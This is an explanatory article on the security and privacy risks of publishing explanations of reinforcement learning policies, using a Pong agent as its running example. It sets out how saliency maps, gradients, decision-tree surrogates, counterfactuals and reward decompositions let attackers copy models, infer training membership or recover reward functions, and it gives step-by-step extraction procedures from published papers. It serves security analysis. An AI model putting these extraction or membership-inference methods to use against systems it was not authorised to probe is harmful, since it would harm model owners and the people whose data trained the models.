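# Security risks of publishing explanations of reinforcement learning policies

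## What an explanation of a policy contains and what an attacker wants

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that bring it reward. Researchers have trained agents to play Go and video games, control robots and run communication networks. Most of these agents choose their actions with a large neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numbers why it chose one action over another. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these choices. Developers can use the explanations to find faults, and users can use them to decide whether to trust the agent. But anyone else who receives an explanation gets the same information, including someone who wants to copy the agent, find out what it was trained on, or make it lose.

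The evidence on these risks is uneven. Researchers have used explanations to attack reinforcement learning agents directly. But most experiments on using explanations to copy models or expose training data have studied classifiers, which sort single inputs into categories and don't take sequences of actions.

### An agent that plays Pong

Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a convenient example because so many of the studies use it. According to the documentation for Farama's *Pong*, a standard research version of the game, the agent moves the right paddle, the computer moves the left one, and each side tries to get the ball past the other. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network to play Pong and six other Atari games using only the screen image and the score.

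The state is the information the agent acts on at a given moment. For this agent, it is the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one frame is not enough because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. An action is a move available to the agent. Pong has six, but *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) notes that three of them duplicate the others, so the agent can only move one way, move the other way or stay put. The reward is +1 when the agent wins a point and −1 when it loses one.

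A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may give a single action or a probability for each action. The sequence of states, actions and rewards in one game is a trajectory, and the total reward is the return. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the return lies between −21 and 21. During training, most algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a point won 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now.

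A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. An action-value function estimates the return if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows its policy. The network of Mnih and colleagues computes an action value for each possible move, and its policy is to take the move with the highest value.

Some reinforcement learning agents generate their own training data. Mnih and colleagues' agent stored each step of play in a memory that held the latest million frames, and trained its network on random samples from that memory. Other agents learn offline, from a fixed set of trajectories recorded beforehand. Offline learning is common in fields such as healthcare, where trial and error would be dangerous, and its training data is the most likely to be private.

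### What the recipient gets

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, found no consensus on how to classify explanations of agents, and proposed another scheme. The classification in Cheng, Yu and Xing's *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the most useful for security because it sorts explanations by what they disclose: parts of the input, moments in a run, training data, or the workings of the policy as a whole.

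A feature-level explanation gives a score to each part of the agent's input. Its usual form is a saliency map, a copy of the screen with the influential regions coloured in. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for a Pong agent by blurring a small patch of the current frame and measuring how far the network's output moved. Write u(I) for the network's raw action scores on the true frames, and u(I′) for its scores after a blur around the point (i, j) at time t. The saliency of that point is then

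S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

They computed this for one point in each five-by-five patch of pixels, or 256 numbers per time step on their agent's 80-by-80 frame, and drew a separate map for the value estimate. The recipient gets two heat maps for every frame of a game. The numbers behind them depend on the raw action scores, which someone watching the paddle move never sees.

Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the computer opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But saliency maps indicated that while the agent lined up the shot, it attended to little besides its own paddle, and not even to the ball. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game and this opponent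 are deterministic, and that it had overfit to that opponent. A developer would want to fix the overfitting, while an attacker would want to try an opponent that plays differently.

State-level explanations rank the moments of a run by how much they decided the return. For the Pong agent the recipient gets a recorded game with an importance score beside each time step, or a few short clips from around the top-scoring moments. *TREX* (2026) describes a method of the latter kind, HIGHLIGHTS, which finds important states and cuts out the play on either side of them. Since a game can run to 10,000 actions, this narrows things down a great deal. Some methods estimate importance from a stock of recorded games, and Cheng and colleagues point out that these are only as good as the recordings. Others substitute random actions at chosen moments and check whether the return suffers. (EDGE and StateMask,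 the two methods that matter most for attacks, take one approach each.)

A dataset-level explanation shows the recipient which training data most influenced the policy. For the Pong agent, it lists pieces of past play with a measure of each one's influence. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces a snapshot of an agent back to individual records in its most recent batch of experience. Another approach groups the training trajectories into clusters, retrains the agent without one cluster, and attributes any resulting change to that cluster. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) re-examines that approach on Seaquest, Breakout and other tasks. For an agent that gathers its own data, a list confined to the latest batch is incomplete. *RL-IF* (2026) separates a record's effect on the network's weights from the effect of those changed weights on how the agent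 plays next, and therefore on what it later learns from.

The risk of publishing a list of influential trajectories depends on its form. Index numbers mean little to an outsider, but printing the trajectories themselves confirms that they were in the training data and leaves an attacker nothing to infer about them. This harms nobody if the agent learned to play Pong, but it might harm someone if the agent learned from patients' treatment histories.

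Finally, a model-level explanation is a readable model that replaces or imitates the policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, made one for Pong using a method called VIPER. VIPER collects games, records which action the network would take in each state, and fits a decision tree to those records, giving extra weight to states where a wrong action would badly hurt the score. The resulting tree had 769 nodes and scored a perfect 21.0, the same as the network. The recipient gets yes-or-no tests on the position and speed of the ball and the movement of the paddle, with each path through the tree ending in up, down or stay.

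The extracted tree is a working Pong player. Someone copying the agent would need to add little more than a routine that reads the positions off the screen, because the tree does not take pixels as input. However, the tree is not the same policy as the original network. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong for verification, and their software found a starting position from which the extracted tree missed the ball. The original network did not have that fault.

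Any kind of explanation may misdescribe the policy. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it reflects what drives the policy. The usual test, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, is to remove or disturb whatever the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's return falls. For the same amount of disturbance, a larger fall means higher fidelity. A feature-level or state-level explanation that passes this test therefore also shows an attacker where interference does the most damage.

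### What attackers want, and what they can see

An attacker may want a copy of the policy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish two motives for copying classifiers. One is theft, where the attacker wants an expensive model without paying to train it. The other is reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, did the second with reinforcement learning agents, copying their policies by imitation and using the copies to attack the originals.

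Other attackers want to know what the agent learned from. In membership inference, the attacker tries to decide whether a given record or trajectory was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests this on single trajectories and on whole collections, and finds agents more vulnerable on collections. A policy can also reveal information about the training environment. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) gives the example of an agent trained to cross a grid map, whose policy still reveals the best moves on that map when somebody runs it elsewhere. This would matter for a robot trained inside a private building, but not for an agent trained on Pong, whose rules are public.

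The remaining goal is to make the agent fail by tampering with its input, forcing bad actions on it, or playing against it in a way it handles badly. The goals overlap because an attacker with a good copy of the policy can practice these attacks on it.

How far any of these attackers gets depends on access, and there are four levels of it:

- **Watching.** The attacker sees the agent behave but has no control over the situations it meets. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, study an attacker who observes a controller at work and already knows something about its reward function and the physics of the system.
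- **Querying.** The attacker chooses inputs and reads the outputs. The attackers in Jagielski and colleagues' study can submit any image they like to a classifier.
- **Receiving explanations.** This comes on top of watching or querying. A publisher that explains three games of its own choosing gives away far less than one that attaches a saliency map to every answer, because in the latter case the attacker decides what to have explained.
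- **Holding the weights.** The attacker has the network itself and can compute anything that it computes.

Real cases fall between these levels. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) copied agents for Cart-Pole, a simulated pole-balancing task. Their attacker could run the agent any number of times from different starting conditions and see every state and action, but could not change the states during a run or see the probabilities the agent assigned to its actions.

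Once the weights are public, an explanation doesn't help an attacker extract the policy. Jagielski and colleagues define exact extraction as making a copy with the same architecture and the same weights, and they show that for common kinds of network this is impossible from inputs and outputs alone. If you multiply the weights going into a neuron by some positive number and divide the weights coming out of it by the same number, the network behaves exactly as before, so you cannot tell from its behaviour which version you have. Someone who downloads the weights already has the exact copy that no extraction attack can produce. They can also draw the saliency maps themselves, which takes only the network and some frames of play.

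The argument applies only to copying. Dataset-level explanations depend on the training records, which someone who holds the weights may not have. A developer who has already published a network may therefore still reveal new information by publishing a list of the training records that shaped it.

### How to tell whether an attack worked

There are two measures of copying. The first is agreement, the share of states in which the copy takes the same action as the original. Chen and colleagues use a finer version, the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, which is zero when they match. Agreement depends on which states are tested. In Pong, it also depends on whether buttons with the same effect count as the same action. If they don't, a copy can play identically and still be scored as disagreeing.

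The other measure is the copy's return relative to the original's, given as a ratio or a gap. The gap is safer for Pong, where returns can be zero or negative. A copy that wins as many points as it loses has a return of 0, so its ratio would also be 0, as if it had learned nothing.

A copy of a policy can earn a high return while often disagreeing with the original, or agree with it almost everywhere and earn little. Bastani and colleagues construct a small chain of states in which one policy departs from the best policy at a single critical state and earns nothing, while another departs from it almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. A thief cares mostly about return, while an attacker using the copy for reconnaissance needs it to match the original's actions, including its mistakes.

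The standard measure of membership inference is membership advantage, which *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defined for supervised models such as classifiers. After a model is trained, a fair coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or from the general population, and the attacker guesses which. The advantage is the true positive rate (the share of training records that the attacker flags as training records) minus the false positive rate (the share of other records that the attacker flags as training records). Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and perfect knowledge gives 1.

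Attacks that make the agent fail are measured by how much they reduce its return or win rate compared with undisturbed play. These two measures can also give different results. An attack that turned every 21–0 victory into a 21–20 victory would cut the return from 21 to 1 but leave the win rate at 100%.

### Marginal leakage

None of these measures alone says what an explanation contributed, because attacks often work without one. Marginal leakage is how much better an attacker does with the explanation than the same attacker, on the same budget, does without it:

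marginal leakage = success with explanations − success without them

In a hypothetical example, an attacker has 100 trajectories from the Pong agent's training data and 100 that were not in it. The attacker tries to identify the training trajectories, first from the agent's actions alone and then from its actions and saliency maps.

| What the attacker sees | Training trajectories flagged | Other trajectories flagged | Membership advantage |
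|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.10 |
| Actions and explanations | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.30 |

The marginal leakage is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A study that ran only the attack with explanations would report 0.30 and attribute all of it to the explanations, although the attacker could have obtained a third of it without them.

The condition that both attackers have the same budget is easy to break. If the attacker with explanations also gets more queries, or a larger network to analyse the explanations, the difference in results partly reflects those advantages. When the goal is to make the agent fail, the fair comparison is with an attacker who interferes just as often but chooses when to do so without explanations.

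The small samples also make these estimates uncertain. With 100 trajectories on each side, the 0.10 in the first row has a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance. If the errors in the two rows are independent, the marginal leakage of 0.20 has a standard error of roughly 0.10, so it is only suggestive.

Even a substantial advantage may be of little use to the attacker in practice. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) warns that the measure is unreliable on its own because it assumes an even split between members and non-members. If only 100 of 10,000 candidate trajectories were in the training data, the attack with explanations, at the same rates as before, would flag 75 of those and 4,455 of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the flagged trajectories would be members.

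## What can be proved about leakage from explanations

For some explanations, you can derive what the recipient learns from the formula behind the explanation. The clearest case is the gradient, the least processed form of feature-level explanation. It lists how fast a score changes as each part of the input changes, and the simplest saliency maps are gradients drawn as pictures.

### A linear score

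Suppose a Pong agent rated one of its moves by multiplying each pixel by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Its input is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so it has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 weights. With x for the pixels and w for the weights, the score is

f(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Raising the first pixel by one unit raises the score by w₁, whatever the other pixels show. Every other pixel likewise has its own fixed weight, so the gradient is the list of weights. An attacker who receives the gradient for any one frame has the whole model.

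An attacker who sees only scores gets one number per query, or one equation in 28,224 unknown weights. They could find each weight by lighting up one pixel at a time, which takes 28,224 queries. With fewer equations, some weights would stay undetermined. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, which takes 784 queries to copy without gradients and one with them.

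Both attackers end up with a perfect copy, so the marginal leakage is the difference in how many queries they need. In *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) accept queries saved as a measure of marginal leakage. The saving matters most when the owner charges for queries or limits them.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Policies are rarely linear, but Milli and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple kind of neural network. Its hidden units are ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. With h hidden units, the network computes

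f(x) = w₁ max(A₁ · x, 0) + … + wₕ max(Aₕ · x, 0)

where Aᵢ is the list of input weights of unit i, and wᵢ is the weight on its output.

At any input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear and its gradient is constant, equal to the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on. When the input crosses the boundary where unit i switches on, the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ, so a single jump exposes all of that unit's weights.

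The network f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − 3 max(x₂, 0) has two inputs and two hidden units. At (−1, 1), only the second unit is on, and the gradient is (0, −3). At (1, 1), both are on, and the gradient is (2, −3). The difference, (2, 0), is the first unit's contribution to the gradient.

The attack on a larger network goes as follows:

1. Draw a random straight line through the space of inputs. The boundary of every hidden unit crosses it somewhere.
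2. Take a stretch of the line whose two ends have different gradients, so that at least one boundary lies between them. Halve it, keep a half whose ends still differ, and go on until the stretch is so short that it almost certainly contains only one boundary. Subtract the two gradients.
3. Move along the line and repeat until there is one difference for each hidden unit.
4. Work out the signs. A jump of a given size could come from one unit switching on or from a unit with the opposite weights switching off. The attacker settles this by reading the network's output at h suitable points and at their mirror images, and solving the 2h linear equations that result.

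Milli and colleagues prove that O(h log(h/δ)) queries are enough for the attack to recover, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network that computes the same function. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units, h, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. No attack can do much better, because the network has dh + h weights and a gradient contains about d numbers, so at least about h gradients are necessary. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of dh queries. They can run the same attack by changing each input slightly in turn to estimate the gradient, which multiplies the number of queries by d.

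A Pong network with 28,224 inputs and one layer of 256 hidden units would have 7,225,600 weights. If each of 256 searches took 50 halvings, enough to shorten a stretch of line by a factor of about 10¹⁵, the attacker would need about 12,800 gradients. An attacker with only outputs would need millions of queries.

Two of the proof's three assumptions about the network can be met without changing what the network computes. The first is that every Aᵢ has length 1, which you can ensure by rescaling the ReLU units. Rescaling changes the weights but leaves the product wᵢAᵢ unchanged, so the attack can recover the product but not the original weights. The second is that no two units point in the same direction, and you can merge any that do.

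The assumption that the Aᵢ are linearly independent restricts the theorem to networks with no more hidden units than inputs. That leaves plenty of room for a Pong agent that sees 28,224 pixels. But the state in Cart-Pole is only four numbers, so the theorem would cover a Cart-Pole network with at most four hidden units. With more units, the jumps would still expose each unit's weights, but the proof of the sign step would fail.

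The attacker must also be able to submit any numbers as input and get exact gradients back. The points on a random line are not Pong screens, and some have negative pixel values, so someone who receives only maps for frames from ordinary games can't run this search. Random noise in the gradients would also break the search, because the algorithm treats any difference between two gradients, however small, as evidence of a boundary.

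### From the theorem to real policies

Most policies that need explaining are too deep for the theorem to cover. The Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues has four convolutional layers, a memory layer of 256 units (an LSTM), and an output layer. LSTM units respond along smooth curves, so there are no regions of constant gradient to search between. A deep network made only of ReLUs does have these regions, but each jump in the gradient mixes the weights of the unit that switched with the weights of other layers. Milli and colleagues left open whether their result extends to even one more layer.

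They tried a cruder method on deeper networks, which was to train a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. They tested it only on image classifiers. The method needs no theorem and works on any architecture, but the saving shrinks as the network gets more complex:

| Classifier | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
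| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Same small network, colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, colour photographs | about a tenth as many | – |

VGG11 and ResNet-18 are standard deep image networks, and the tenfold saving is for reaching 75% accuracy. Gradients helped very little when the attacker guessed the wrong architecture and used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. A tenfold saving is still useful to an attacker, but it is far smaller than the factor of d in the theorem. It also may not carry over to policies, where small errors in the copy can lead it into states that were absent from its training data.

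Policies often have a softmax output, which turns the action scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If you add the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change. The probabilities and their gradients can therefore reveal only the differences between scores. This protects nothing worth protecting, because the differences determine the policy. Suppose the score of each action a is linear, with weights wₐ. Then the gradient of the log-probability of that action is

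∇ log π(a | x) = wₐ − Σ_b π(b | x) w_b

The sum is the same for every action, so subtracting the gradients for two actions leaves the difference between their weights. Pong has three distinct moves, so three gradients from a single frame would be enough to copy such a policy exactly.

A softmax makes the attack sensitive to rounding when the agent is confident. With two actions, Milli and colleagues' formula recovers the weights by dividing the gradient of the probability p by p(1 − p). This multiplies any rounding error in the gradient by 4 when the agent is undecided (p = 0.5), and by about 1,000 when p = 0.999. An attacker who can choose which states to ask about would therefore pick those where the agent is undecided.

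Publishers also process gradients before showing them. SmoothGrad, a common method for cleaning up saliency maps, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. For a linear score, these gradients are all the same, so their average is still the exact list of weights. For a ReLU network, averaging blurs the jumps in the gradient, and the exact search no longer applies. But Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between training copies on SmoothGrad maps and training them on raw gradients, even though they had tuned SmoothGrad to give the best-looking maps.

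Normalising a map so that its largest value is 1 hides even less in the linear case. It removes only the overall scale, which the attacker can recover from one score. Publishing the size of each value without its sign hides more, because the attacker must find 28,224 signs some other way.

### What a perturbation map leaves out

The maps that Greydanus and colleagues made don't use gradients. Each number S in a map is half the squared change in the raw action scores after a blur around one point. Suppose again that the scores are linear. If Δ is the change that the blur makes to the pixels, then

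S = ½ Σₐ (wₐ · Δ)²

The map contains much less information than a gradient. On the 80-by-80 frame, a gradient has 6,400 numbers for each action, while the map has 256 numbers for all the actions together. Each number in the map combines the weights across a neighbourhood of pixels.

Squaring and adding also erase the direction of the effect and the action it belongs to. Swapping the network's outputs for "up" and "down" leaves every map of the policy unchanged, because the sum contains the same terms in a different order, but it makes the agent move its paddle the wrong way. This holds for any network, linear or not, so the maps alone can never determine the policy, although somebody who also watches the agent play would notice the swap at once.

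Most of a Pong screen is also plain background. Blurring a plain area doesn't change it, so Δ and therefore S are zero there, whatever the weights are. A gradient would include those weights too.

Perturbation maps are still not safe. If there is only one linear score, the attacker can compute the size of w · Δ from each number in the map, and an attacker who chooses the frames can put a bright dot wherever they want to probe. But each map gives only 256 numbers, so recovering 6,400 unknown weights would take at least 25 maps, whereas one gradient would be enough. Even then, the attacker would not know the sign of the score. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because gradient maps of Atari agents were hard to read, not to limit leakage.

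### A tree is already a copy

A model-level explanation such as VIPER's Pong tree is already an approximate copy of the policy, so nobody has to reconstruct one from it. The owner might hope to give away less by publishing a smaller and more readable tree. Bastani and colleagues report the smallest trees that reached various scores, using VIPER and using DAGGER, an older imitation method:

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
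|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Cutting the VIPER tree to 127 nodes, a sixth of its original size, lowers its score by only one point. The owner could avoid giving away a strong player only by publishing a tree that explains a mediocre one.

DAGGER needs only the network's choice of action in each state, whereas VIPER also uses the network's action values to give critical states more weight. An attacker who can query the agent for its actions but can't see its action values could therefore still train a perfect tree with DAGGER, though it would be about ten times larger than VIPER's. The published tree saves this attacker work and queries, and it may be the only way for an attacker who can't query the agent at all to get a copy of this quality.

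Bastani and colleagues prove that over a run of T steps, the copy's return falls short of the network's by at most Tε plus a small term. Here ε is the training error, which counts a wrong action more heavily where it could do more harm. But the proof assumes a kind of training that decision trees don't allow, so it covers only an idealised version of VIPER, which in practice fits its trees by a heuristic. The theorem therefore shows that close copies are possible in principle, but finding out how close a published tree is requires testing it. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes achieved a return of 4,014, which is 96% of the network's 4,189.

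A tree of that size is a poor explanation. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that you can always compute the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. An attacker can still use the tree by running it on a computer. Once the tree is published, the owner can't limit its use. Oksuz and colleagues treat released surrogate models as a separate route of attack because controls on individual queries have no effect on a file that the attacker already has.

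### Explanations that print the training data

Some dataset-level explanations also disclose training data by construction. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach of retraining an agent without one cluster of its training data, and applied it to agents that learn offline. To explain a decision, the method finds the groups of similar trajectories whose removal changes the chosen action most, then picks the one whose removal changes the training data least. It displays the three trajectories from that group that best fit the situation.

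In the grid-world, a simple navigation task, the display shows the whole path, with every action and its time step. For Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, it shows six screens from each trajectory, with the actions taken.

How much of the dataset leaks depends on which groups of trajectories the method keeps choosing. The grid-world agent learned from 60 trajectories, and each explanation shows three, so 20 explanations could in principle reveal them all. But Deshmukh and colleagues attributed every decision they explained to one of just three groups out of ten, which held the experience of reaching goals and avoiding lava. Trajectories in the other seven groups never appeared. In Seaquest, however, the attributions were spread over all eight groups, so a publisher can't count on most of the data staying hidden.

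The selection could be a privacy problem for medical data, and Deshmukh and colleagues suggest surgery as a use for their method. If only a few patients in a dataset had an unusual treatment, leaving them out may well change what the policy recommends, and they may also be the easiest patients to recognise.

Printing less of each trajectory would help somewhat. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to short segments of behaviour, because a long trajectory may contain several different behaviours. Publishing a segment still reveals training data. Publishing only a label, such as "filling up with oxygen" for one of the Seaquest groups, reveals only that the training data contained that sort of behaviour. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change what the publisher releases,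 rules out printing real records.

### Working out the reward

An attacker may also want the reward function, the rule that assigned rewards during training. Pong's is public, but one for a delivery robot or a trading agent may have taken long and expensive tuning, and a competitor who had it could train their own agent.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. A basic problem is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some simple cases. If every action earned the same reward, any behaviour would be optimal, including the behaviour observed. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent should do. The same behaviour may also be optimal under two quite different reward functions.

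A less obvious case is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In Pong, Φ might be higher when the paddle is close to the ball. The agent then earns a bonus for approaching the ball and pays a penalty for moving away. Over a whole game, though, the bonus at each step cancels against the penalty at the next, and all that remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every way of playing from that start gains or loses the same amount, so the best way of playing is still the best. An observer can't tell whether the designer included the bonus. Watching for longer doesn't help either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the ambiguity as what remains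 after an unlimited amount of data.

Published action values remove most of it. The action value Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next state, so you can rearrange this to get the reward:

expected reward = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(s′)

An attacker who knows an action's value can calculate its reward if they also know the discount factor γ, how the environment responds to actions, and the values of the possible next states. For example, if the action has a value of 0.50, the next state has a value of 0.40 and γ is 0.99, the reward is 0.50 − 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.104. If the action can lead to either of two states, its value determines only the average reward, not the reward for reaching each one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that anything that can be computed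 from action values is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the action values are. A policy that can be computed from action values therefore never reveals more about the reward than they do.

Reward decomposition goes further, because it splits the reward into named parts. The designer writes the reward as a sum of components, and the agent learns a separate action value for each one. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), researchers first did this to make learning more efficient, and only later used it for explanation. Saulières describes a version that compares two actions component by component. Here is a hypothetical example for a driving agent that chose to brake:

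| Component | Value of braking | Value of keeping speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Avoiding collisions | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Total | 1 | −1 | +2 |

Someone watching the car learns only that the total difference was positive. The explanation also reveals that the designer rewarded progress and penalised collisions, and how the agent weighed the two in this decision. An attacker who has the action values for each component can apply the rearranged formula to each one in turn and recover the designer's separate rewards.

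Publishing the action values reveals more than publishing only the last column, the differences between them. Potential shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the differences stay the same. A chart of differences therefore can't reveal whether a component has been shaped. This is little obstacle to an attacker who wants to train a rival agent, because every shaped version leads to the same optimal behaviour. The attacker does lack coverage, since each chart describes only two actions in one state.

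An attacker can sometimes reduce the ambiguity without explanations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents whose training rewards them for keeping their choices somewhat random. These agents' action probabilities contain more information than a single best action would. The paper proves that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from policies trained on that reward under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. If an owner runs such an agent in several environments, an attacker may already be able to learn part of what a reward explanation would disclose.

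## Experiments on classifiers that publish explanations

The theorem about gradients covers only simple networks and attackers who can submit any input. Finding out what explanations reveal about an ordinary trained model requires attacking one, and most researchers who have done so chose classifiers. Their results differ widely. They gave their attackers different kinds of access, and many never ran the same attack without explanations.

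### Copying from counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that the model would have classified differently. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan at a slightly higher income. The altered input usually lies near the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. An attacker needs to locate this boundary to copy the model.

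Suppose a bank approves a loan if 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 15, with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars. It refuses an applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1, who scores 10. The nearest counterfactual, which is the closest point on the approval boundary, is an income of 2.6 and savings of 1.8. The step to it is (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction as the weights (3, 4). An applicant who is given this counterfactual knows the direction of the boundary and a point on it, and can work out the whole rule. For a linear classifier with any number of features, one exact nearest counterfactual is as useful as a gradient.

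Real tools rarely return the exact nearest point, and may instead change as few features as possible or return an actual record from the training data. The attacker can still use the result as a labelled example, and Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied classifiers by training on counterfactuals. This can misplace the copy's boundary, because a query may be far from the true boundary while its counterfactual is right next to it. For example, if the true threshold is 10, the query is 4 and the counterfactual is 10.1, a copy that sets its threshold halfway between the two points will set it at 7.05.

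In DualCF, an attack by Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), the attacker deals with this by requesting the counterfactual of the counterfactual. This returns a point just on the other side, say 9.9, so after two queries the copy's threshold is at 10. An attacker who sees only labels, and knows that 20 is above the threshold, would need seven queries to get equally close by repeatedly halving the gap between 4 and 20. With more features, they would have to repeat the search in many directions, so DualCF would save more queries.

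### Copying from feature scores

In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) left counterfactuals out of their attack, partly because including them would have made the attack too easy to be novel. They used two common kinds of feature score instead. LIME alters an input in various ways, fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, and lists the most important features with the range of values each falls in. SHAP gives each feature its average contribution to the prediction over all combinations of the other features.

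Their attacker sees only the predicted label and the explanation, and starts with a few known records of each class. The attack has four steps:

1. Submit a record and find the three features with the highest scores.
2. Make new records by changing those features. With LIME, move each one just past the edge of its range. With SHAP, which gives no ranges, move it by a chosen step.
3. Submit the new records and repeat, with a limit on how many belong to each class.
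4. Train a copy on all the records and the labels that came back.

In one example, the target classifier predicts which crop suits a field and outputs "orange" for a field with a humidity of 91.71. LIME's range for humidity ends at 88.50, so the attacker next tries 88.49, just outside that range.

The main targets were simple models, such as decision trees and logistic regression (a linear score turned into a probability), trained on six small or medium-sized datasets. For comparison, Oksuz and colleagues quote the number of queries that earlier attacks needed for a perfect copy:

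| Target | Explanation | Queries | Agreement with target | Queries in earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, logistic regression | LIME | 100 | 1.00 | 644 |
| Iris flowers, decision tree | LIME | 10 | 1.00 | 246 and 361 |
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | SHAP | 100 | 0.992 | – |
| Adult income, logistic regression | SHAP | 1,000 | 0.998 | 1,485 |
| Adult income, decision tree | SHAP | 1,000 | 0.937 | 18,323 and 244,188 |

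These savings do not measure marginal leakage. The earlier attackers kept querying until their copies were perfect, and these figures do not show how good the copies were after 1,000 queries. Some attackers also had different information, such as confidence scores or which leaf of the tree a record reached. Oksuz and colleagues ran a baseline without explanations, but it sends no queries and trains only on the attacker's initial records. A fair control would start from the same records and send the same number of queries, but change features at random.

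Such a control might do well on the easy datasets. The Iris data has 150 flowers, and the test set is 15% of them, so perfect agreement means agreeing on about 22 flowers. With five known records per class, the SHAP attack after ten queries was hardly better than the baseline before any queries.

Comparing the two explanations gives better evidence. On the Nursery data, which has eight features, none clearly more important than the others, agreement was around 0.91 with LIME and 0.81 with SHAP, even though the attacker with SHAP started with five times as many records. LIME's ranges therefore seem useful to an attacker, but this comparison doesn't measure how much either explanation helps compared with no explanation.

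The attack fails on images because LIME and SHAP scores for single pixels are too uniform to guide it. The best controlled evidence on copying image classifiers still comes from Milli and colleagues, who found that using gradients reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of between ten and several hundred.

### Finding training records from gradients

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tests whether explanations help with membership inference. The attacker submits a record, receives a prediction and a gradient, and calculates the variance of the gradient across the features. If the variance is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains a shadow model, an imitation of the target trained on similar data. Because the attacker knows which records the shadow model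 was trained on, they can find the threshold that best separates those records from others.

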